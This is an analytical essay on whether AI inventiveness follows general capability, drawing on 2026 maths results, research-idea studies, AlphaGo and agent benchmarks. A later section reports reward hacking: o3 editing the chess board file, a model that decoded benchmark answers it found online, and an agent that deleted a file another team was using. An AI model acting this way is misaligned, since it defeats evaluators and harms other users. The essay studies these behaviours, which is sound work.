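In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. A computer can confirm that a DNA sequence is unlike any known one, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. Their function was still unknown in early October.

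The discovery also led to a dispute about credit. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents searched quickly and widely, but people may have supplied the idea of where to look.

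### Capability or search?

The best argument that creativity follows capability is that general-purpose models produced these results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, unlike AlphaGo, can also write software and answer everyday questions, and their families are among the leaders on general indexes. If inventiveness were a separate ability, we might expect some specialist or middling model to have made a few of the discoveries. Little of this work seems to need an elaborate search. In *Mathematics of the Future*, the mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

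But a single prompt can trigger a lot of hidden computation. Several of the results came from unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how much extra training in mathematics those models received. The companies with the most capable models also have the most computing power and employ some of the best mathematicians, so capability, search and expert guidance tend to increase together. Between Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and its success three months later, OpenAI published a related result and an expert spent weeks working with the model. Nobody has shown how much each change contributed to the success.

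Most of the failures are invisible too. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that successes alone don't show how many attempts failed, or how much computing power and guidance the successful ones needed. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems to get its 377 results, its success rate was 38%. If it tried 10,000, the rate was under 4%. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is much less plausible for the most famous problem.

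The main argument for search is that the successes are concentrated where candidates can be checked. Most are in mathematics and nearby fields, including an attack on a proposed standard for digital signatures. The biological result is the least certain. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

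But checkers could produce this cluster in more than one way. They let a system discard thousands of failures, which is the search explanation. They also provide rewards for reinforcement learning, so models get more practice in these fields and become better at proposing ideas in them. Finally, they make success easy for people to recognise. A model might have equally original ideas about history or management, but nobody could verify them in a day.

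Some checkers also guide a search much less than others. AlphaEvolve gets a score for every program, so it can improve a little at a time. A proof assistant only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't measure how close a failed attempt at a problem like the Riemann hypothesis came, although it can confirm smaller results along the way. Success on such problems therefore depends more on a model's ability to choose promising directions.

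Researchers could separate the explanations by giving weaker and stronger models the same starting information, checker and number of attempts, then allowing the weaker models more attempts. If a strong model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and a weaker one solves it once in 10,000, the weaker one can make up for the difference with a hundred times as many attempts. If the weaker model still hasn't solved the problem after a million varied attempts, it probably lacks something that search can't easily replace. AlphaEvolve's results with a small model are a modest version of this experiment, but nobody has published such an experiment for the famous problems of 2026.

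### New concepts or only new proofs

Mathematicians disagree about how original the results are. The quasi-Riemann proof is the best understood of the major ones, because specialists have worked through it. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one introduced none and relied on hidden connections between existing ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", which in Boden's terms is combinational creativity.

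Alpöge describes one idea behind the full Riemann proof as "new and shocking". On a first look, Tao thought that the proof used the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, which suggests another synthesis. In March, he had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. A new connection would be enough to make the proof highly creative, even if it did not transform the subject. But written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Williams concludes that it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

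Idrissi is more sceptical about what models contribute. In Idrissi's research, they suggest approaches and find counterexamples, but show little evidence of sustained theory-building or of an ability to identify which results should organise a paper. This is one mathematician's experience from before the Riemann proof, but none of the 2026 results clearly demonstrates that kind of work either.

The distinction matters because mathematicians often value a problem for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. An answer would make little practical difference to weather forecasting, so most of the benefit would come from understanding why the answer was true.

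Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. *After Math*, by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Duede (2026), discusses whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison works well for proving a given statement, where the rules are fixed and a computer can check the proof. It works less well for deciding which statements are worth proving, or for inventing a definition that mathematicians will still find useful in fifty years, because a proof assistant can't score either of those.

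## Research ideas that cannot be checked quickly

In most of science, nobody can tell whether an idea is good until someone has spent months on it, and experts who judge it beforehand often disagree. A language model can propose thousands of ideas, but there is no tool like a proof assistant to pick out the good ones.

### Ratings before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and models. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In the study, 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote one idea for a prompting project on one of seven topics, and an agent built on Claude wrote ideas on the same topics. After all the ideas were edited into the same style, 79 researchers, including 24 of the writers, reviewed them without knowing which came from the model. On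 a scale of 1 to 10, novelty ratings averaged 5.64 for the model's ideas and 4.84 for people's. People's ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The model had an advantage because it wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and then ranked them, while most of the people thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The ratings were also unreliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in two, the halves agreed only 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% for guessing.

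Only about 200 ideas in each set of 4,000 were not duplicates, although the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The study identified duplicates by embedding similarity, which can overstate repetition. But each batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, so a longer run would have added little.

The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the people's ideas and 24 of the model's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers rated without knowing the source of the idea.

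| Rating | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four ratings. People's ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the model's early advantage disappeared, but only weak evidence that people's ideas were better.

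The table probably exaggerates the model's losses. Before the work began, the 24 model ideas in this study led people's ideas by 1.17 points for expected effectiveness, but the lead was less than 0.5 among all the ideas in the 2024 study. Ratings that are high partly by luck tend to fall when the ideas are rated again. Starting from a lead of 0.5, the model's ideas lost about 1.2 points relative to people's, instead of 1.8. Researchers also spent less time on the model's ideas than on people's (94 hours compared with 113).

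Much of the fall in ratings seems to have come from reviewers having more information once the work was done. They had often assumed that a method would succeed, but with the results in hand they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Ratings of the proposals were mostly poor predictors of ratings of the finished work, which is a problem for any test that scores proposals alone, such as LiveIdeaBench.

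### Ideas from current models

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tracked research ideas from six current models from proposal to results. Each model read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, first alone and then as a team of copies. Two coding agents tried to run all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last. Three models then judged the results.

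The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. They also identified experiments that went beyond the original paper and that few, if any, of ten researchers would have listed. The table calls these "non-obvious".

| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | Non-obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 67% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 65% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 59% | 60% |
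| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 53% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 27% | 19% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 11% | 17% |

The four larger models did much better than the two smaller ones, Luna and Muse Spark, at proposing sound and valuable experiments. But in this study, a model's general capability was a poor guide to how original its proposals were. Although GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra proposed six times as many non-obvious experiments as Fable. Even the smaller models proposed more of them than Fable did.

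OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may differ in how they interpret a request for novel research rather than in ability, in which case another prompt could close the gap. The less obvious experiments also weren't necessarily the more promising ones, since the judges recommended a larger study more often for the Claude models' experiments than for those of Astra and Sol. Two of the three judges were models that Kanke was also testing, though Astra and Sol came out ahead with each judge.

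Different models often had the same idea. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or in teams. Across all the papers, 44% of the experiments matched an obvious follow-up that a model had listed after reading only the paper.

*rTaste* included no human ideas for comparison and limited each experiment to 45 minutes, so it doesn't replicate or overturn the 2025 result. An idea that needs months of work could fail in ways that such a short test would miss.

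### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results in its definition. Taste differs from having ideas. A scientist with few original ideas may be very good at recognising a colleague's best one, while a more inventive scientist may waste years on the wrong problem.

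In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured taste by asking models to choose between proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs of model-written proposals. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that models' ability to judge proposals lags behind their other abilities, but each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The benchmark also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

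Models also seem to be poor judges of their own ideas. Before any experiments ran, each model in Kanke's study ranked its five proposals for a paper. Its first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But there was no clear evidence that its first choice was better than the proposal it had written first.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' choices with those of whole research communities. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. A model judge divided each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and checked whether each part of a human paper matched a similar proposal. Rarer matches counted for more, according to the formula

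weight = −log₂(p)

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. If half of them match, the weight is 1, and if one in sixteen does, it is 4. By this measure, human papers matched one another at 11% to 14%, depending on the area. The models reached only about 18% of that level. They matched people's problems and motivations far more often than their concrete approaches and plans.

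Newer models did not do better. In research on machine learning systems, when models could read one another's proposals, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 2.32%.

A proposal with a low match to human papers could be ahead of its time. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that shared no ideas with a human paper received the worst ratings, so they were probably weaker rather than overlooked. However, the published papers had an advantage because researchers had already tested their ideas and could drop those that failed. Experts may also undervalue very original ideas.

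*TasteVal* measures taste by results, but only for designing and interpreting experiments. A model plans experiments on one of eight machine-learning problems, and a separate coding agent runs them. If the best human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, though the true average could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37.

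This part of taste follows general capability closely. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with every 15.7 points before then. As with other benchmarks, release dates may account for part of the relationship.

Good experimental taste didn't require much originality in these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final solutions by models, and it found none with a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts' solutions had no such component either, and 72% of them combined known methods. Combining known methods skilfully may have worked so well on these problems that nobody needed a new one.

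Taste therefore appears more closely related to capability on some measures than on others. Models improve quickly at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed and each attempt gets a score. There is much less evidence that they are improving at choosing the goal, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure.

### More papers, but how many new ideas?

If AI makes it easier to write papers than to have good ideas, the number of papers should grow faster than the number of original ones. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, offers some evidence. Its monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and on 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a "stopgap" while it improves its procedures.

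Submissions to arXiv were already growing before AI tools became common. They roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, and at that rate there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026. The remaining 15,700 or so are a rough estimate of the recent acceleration, which is probably due mainly to AI.

The figures are weak evidence about originality, because nobody has counted how many submissions contain new ideas. The number of original papers could have doubled too, even as moderators saw more thin ones. Researchers may also divide one project into several papers because universities reward long publication lists. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, argues that the limit reflects how much time volunteer moderators have. It doesn't measure how much good research exists. It may not reduce the total much either, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper,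 and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

### Generation, selection or feedback?

Models might fall short in research because they generate too few good ideas, can't select the best ones, or get too little feedback on which ideas work.

Better selection would help even if the ideas stayed the same. In *rTaste*, 73 of the 415 experiments, or 18%, were sound, valuable, new and non-obvious. If these were spread at random across sets of five, 62% of sets would contain at least one. A perfect judge would find it every time, while a random pick would be a good experiment only 18% of the time. The models' first choices were no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new. In the 2024 study, one of the researchers also chose ideas from the model's pool by hand. These ideas had an average overall rating of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for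 the model's own selection, although nobody knew yet whether the ideas would work.

But selection can't supply ideas missing from the pool. In *IdeaTaste*, collecting up to 17 times as many proposals still left the models well below the human level. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas cover a much narrower range than people's. Models tend to combine a prominent technique with something closely related, while people more often replace one weak part of a method or separate two effects that others had confused.

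A lack of feedback may explain much of the trouble with selection. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. AI agents can do useful research when benchmarks provide feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception, and the agents' best training methods significantly reduced these behaviours.

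Models could also learn from past results which ideas to select. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models on pairs of published ideas to predict which will do better on a benchmark. This would be harder in fields where experiments take years and researchers rarely publish their failures. But human scientists develop taste in those fields too, so slow feedback can't be the whole explanation.

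The evidence suggests that models' most immediate weakness is choosing among their own ideas, probably because feedback is scarce. The narrow range of those ideas is a further limit. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2025 study with a current model, having experts choose half of its ideas and the model choose the rest. If the experts' choices worked much better than the model's, selection would be the main problem. If both halves did badly compared with people's ideas, the model would probably need better ideas to choose from.

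## New strategies in games and open-ended tasks

The clearest examples of inventive systems without general competence come from games, because new ideas are easier to test there. A game of Go has a winner within hours, while research ideas are hard to judge because their results take so long. A program can also play millions of games against itself and learn which unusual moves work.

### How AlphaGo found move 37

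A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. The policy network learned from 30 million positions in games between people to estimate how likely a strong human player was to make each move, and it predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time. The team then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and trained it to favor moves that led to wins. The value network learned from 30 million self-play games to estimate who would win from any position.

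During a match, AlphaGo simulated many continuations before each move. At every step of a simulation, it chose the move with the highest total of two numbers. One was the move's average result so far. The other was a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.4 and another has a probability of 0.0001. The first move's bonus starts out 4,000 times as large, but after the search has tried it 3,999 times, the two bonuses are equal. If the unlikely move then leads to better positions, its average rises and the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo finally plays the move it has tried most often.

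In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game. These odds measure only how surprising the moves were. A typical position probably has many terrible moves that are just as unlikely, so move 37 was creative because it was both unlikely and strong. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing move 37 he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

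Without search, the self-play version of AlphaGo's policy network beat the human-trained version in more than 80% of games. But AlphaGo played better when the human-trained version guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to concentrate on the single best one. Post-training can narrow a language model's answers in much the same way.

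A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top player 3–0. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185. No person has reached 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By the standard Elo formula, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

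AlphaGo shows that a system can be inventive in one field with almost no general capability. Google said after the match that machines were still a long way from performing the full range of human intellectual tasks. But AlphaGo doesn't show that originality is separable from skill at Go, because it found move 37 with the same search it used for ordinary moves, and its training rewarded only winning. The method also needs exact rules and a clear winner, which most creative work lacks.

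### What people learned from the programs

People would have learned little from AlphaGo's unusual moves if those moves had been isolated oddities. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move by using a strong program to compare the move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. They measured each game's novelty by how early it reached a sequence of moves not seen in any previous game.

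The quality of human play in Go had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs appeared in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, although the growing number of past games makes this harder every year. Novel moves improved the most. After controlling for the player and the stage of the game, they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index before the programs appeared, and 0.09 points lower afterwards.

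Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and the quality of these moves improved too. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had departed from every earlier one. Access to the programs probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who couldn't use the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

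However, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 players have chosen the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often. Players can abandon old human habits while copying the same program, so their moves may have become more novel compared with past play but less varied from one player to the next.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had taught itself to play without human games. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the continuations it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another program to learn, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not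 in human ones.

They then turned the patterns into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue an attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose its moves more often than before. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result suggests that AlphaZero's unusual moves reflect ideas that people can learn.

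Many of these ideas combined familiar chess concepts in ways that broke human rules of thumb. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain concepts with certain positions, while AlphaZero developed its own associations. AlphaZero's lack of human knowledge may have helped it find original ideas.

### Do language model agents devise strategies or recall them?

Language models start with a great deal of human knowledge, so a strategy that looks inventive may come from their training data. Researchers try to limit recall by setting problems in which the usual approach fails. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests of this kind. MacGyver consists of everyday problems that require unusual uses of objects, and EscapeBench is a set of text-based escape-room games.

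Park and colleagues object that EscapeBench gives credit only for the route its designers planned. Their test, MUTATE, has ten text-based scenarios with several routes to each goal. In one, the agent can deal with a beehive by putting on protective clothing and removing the nest, calming the bees with smoke from a burning newspaper, ringing an expert whose number is on a flyer, or luring the swarm to a tree. The agent gets four attempts at each scenario, and a route that has worked once is blocked the next time. The main score is the share of the 56 planned routes that the agent finds. A language model also rates the originality of attempts that did not succeed immediately.

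| Family | Stronger model: routes found | Weaker model: routes found | Stronger model: originality | Weaker model: originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5) | 54% | 45% | 2.76 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.4 (full, mini) | 48% | 16% | 2.65 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3 (235B, 30B) | 39% | 13% | 2.76 | 2.60 |
| Llama 4 (Maverick, Scout) | 23% | 13% | 2.26 | 2.28 |

People found 80% of the routes on average. In every model family, the stronger model found more routes than the weaker one, but their originality ratings differed much less. This suggests that general capability matters more for finding strategies that work than for having unusual ideas.

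Park and colleagues say that the two measures do not vary together, but the correlation in their data is 0.68 across the eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.94. Much of the measured correlation comes from the low originality of both Llama models, which may reflect how that family was trained more than how capable it is.

The models often replaced one tool with another without changing their approach. Claude considered using detergent, a metal pipe and a coin on a rusty gate, all for lubrication or leverage. Park and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the agent's instructions and memory, but not the model itself. When the agent got stuck, the new system prompted the model for ideas without mentioning the goal or the earlier failures, then reintroduced both to choose among the ideas.

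All four of the stronger models improved. GPT-5.4 found 68% of the routes, up from 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick found 52%, up from 23%, which put it slightly above GPT-5.4's original score. This is good evidence that an agent's success at finding strategies can change independently of the underlying model's general capability. The evidence that the models became more inventive is weaker, because a better record of past failures alone raised GPT-5.4 to 59%, which accounts for about half of its total gain, and originality ratings fell for Claude and Qwen.

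None of this shows whether the models devise strategies or recall them. Park and colleagues wrote the scenarios by hand, so the exact puzzles were probably new to the models. But beekeepers have long used smoke to calm bees, so an agent that tries smoke may only be applying a familiar fact.

Games with rules invented for the test would give an agent less to recall, because it would have to learn what each action does by playing. Negotiation between several players is harder to interpret, because an agent could beat weak opponents with standard bargaining tactics. Researchers would need to compare its moves with earlier play, as Shin and colleagues did for Go.

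### Solutions the designers did not plan

AI agents sometimes follow the literal wording of a task in a way that its designers did not expect. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36% of its runs.

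This is a form of reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as training that leads a model to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The term now also covers similar behaviour after training. Some of these solutions take considerable ingenuity. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

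Other exploits need no new idea. The test tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), for example, give agents opportunities to skip a required check. Editing the chess file falls in between, because it was unusual for a chess player but fairly obvious to a programmer who could see the file.

### Why cheating rates do not measure inventiveness

Frequent cheating can look like a sign of inventiveness, because an agent has to find an unplanned solution before it can use one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test repeats each of its 25 scenarios five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

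| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates measured inventiveness, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be nearly 80 times as inventive as GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that supplied the main ideas for the new spanning-tree algorithm. The rates instead combine an ability with a tendency:

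cheating rate = chance of finding a route × chance of taking it once found

A low cheating rate can't show whether an agent failed to notice shortcuts or noticed them and did the task properly. An agent that finds a shortcut in 80% of runs and takes it in 1% of those has a cheating rate of 0.8%, the same as an agent that finds one in 1% of runs and takes it in 80% of those.

A high cheating rate is slightly more informative, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have found a way to cheat in at least 62.8% of its runs. But some of the ways to cheat were easy to find. In one example from Faisal, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test counts this as cheating, though deleting the file took less imagination than finding a safe way to make room.

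The tendency to cheat can also change sharply while the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Copying may explain that result, but the effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy. On that problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Seeing one cheat probably didn't make the agents much more inventive, so most of the difference likely reflects a greater willingness to cheat.

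Small changes to the instructions also affect how models behave. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested older models in several scenarios, including a version of the chess task. The models were so sensitive to simple rewording that the paper calls such tests noisy and easy to game.

Researchers could plant shortcuts in tasks to measure an agent's ability to find them separately from its tendency to use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one, and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. To test ability, researchers could ask agents to report every shortcut they can find and give credit for each. To test tendency, they could point out a shortcut and see whether the agent takes it. A model that reported many shortcuts others had missed, but never used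 one, would do well on the first test and have a cheating rate of zero.

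## Dangerous capabilities that depend on new ideas

A model may need only broad knowledge and reliability to help someone carry out a known kind of attack, and an index of general capability should track both reasonably well. Devising a new kind of attack may take inventiveness, which such an index mostly doesn't measure. In 2026, AI systems did unexpectedly well at breaking into networks, attacking cryptography and speeding up AI research, but it is unclear how much of this required new ideas.

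### Known and novel threats in safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model is rated High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology, High covers helping novices create "known biological or chemical threats", while Critical covers enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". In cybersecurity, Critical includes devising "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

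OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development for one rated Critical, the higher rating. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach.

A model can earn a Critical rating without being inventive. In cybersecurity, it qualifies if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, in many well-defended critical systems. Each flaw would be a new discovery, but the model might find them all with one standard method.

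Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education. The novel threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. The test for the novel threshold is whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model might pass this test by knowing what those specialists know, although they presumably also contribute new ideas.

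Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels. In a definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), these are levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" unless the company takes precautions. The definition depends on how severe the harm would be, whether or not the method is new. Google therefore doesn't have to decide what counts as novel, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording requires. But a severity test gives less indication of whether a developer should look for knowledge or for inventiveness.

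### How much novelty each danger needs

The table roughly ranks five dangerous capabilities by how much they need new ideas and by how quickly someone can tell whether an attempt has worked.

| Capability | Need for new ideas | How to check an attempt | Speed of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Low for weak targets, higher for hardened ones | See whether the attack gains access | Fast |
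| Cryptanalysis (breaking codes and signatures) | High for schemes that experts have studied | Check the mathematics or try the attack on small keys | Fast |
| AI research | Low for improving known methods, higher for new directions | Train a model and score it | Hours to months |
| Biology | Low for known threats, high for novel ones | Laboratory work | Slow |
| Persuasion | Probably low | See whether people change their minds | Slow and hard to score |

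A large search can make up for a lack of inventiveness when checking is fast, so a model with a middling index score and a lot of computing power might find a new attack. If checking is slow, an attacker can test only a few ideas and has to choose them well, and current models seem to have difficulty choosing ideas well in research.

Even a fast check can be risky for an attacker. If each failed attempt on a monitored network has a 2% chance of alerting the defenders, 100 failed attempts have an 87% chance of alerting them. Attackers can avoid some of this risk by looking for flaws in their own copy of the target's software.

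### A hardened network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

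The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Without defenders, failed attempts used up only time and computing power. The results don't show how often the models would succeed against a company that was trying to stop them.

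The institute said that, besides reusing known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired tools of their own. It had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. The work was original in that nobody had laid out the route in advance. But a new route can consist entirely of familiar techniques, and Boden would call finding such a route exploratory creativity. Comparing each step with published attacks would help show whether any of the techniques were new.

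The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are relevant to the part of the threshold about novel strategies because the network was hardened and the models had no human help. Whether the strategies were novel depends on whether an unplanned combination of known steps counts as novel.

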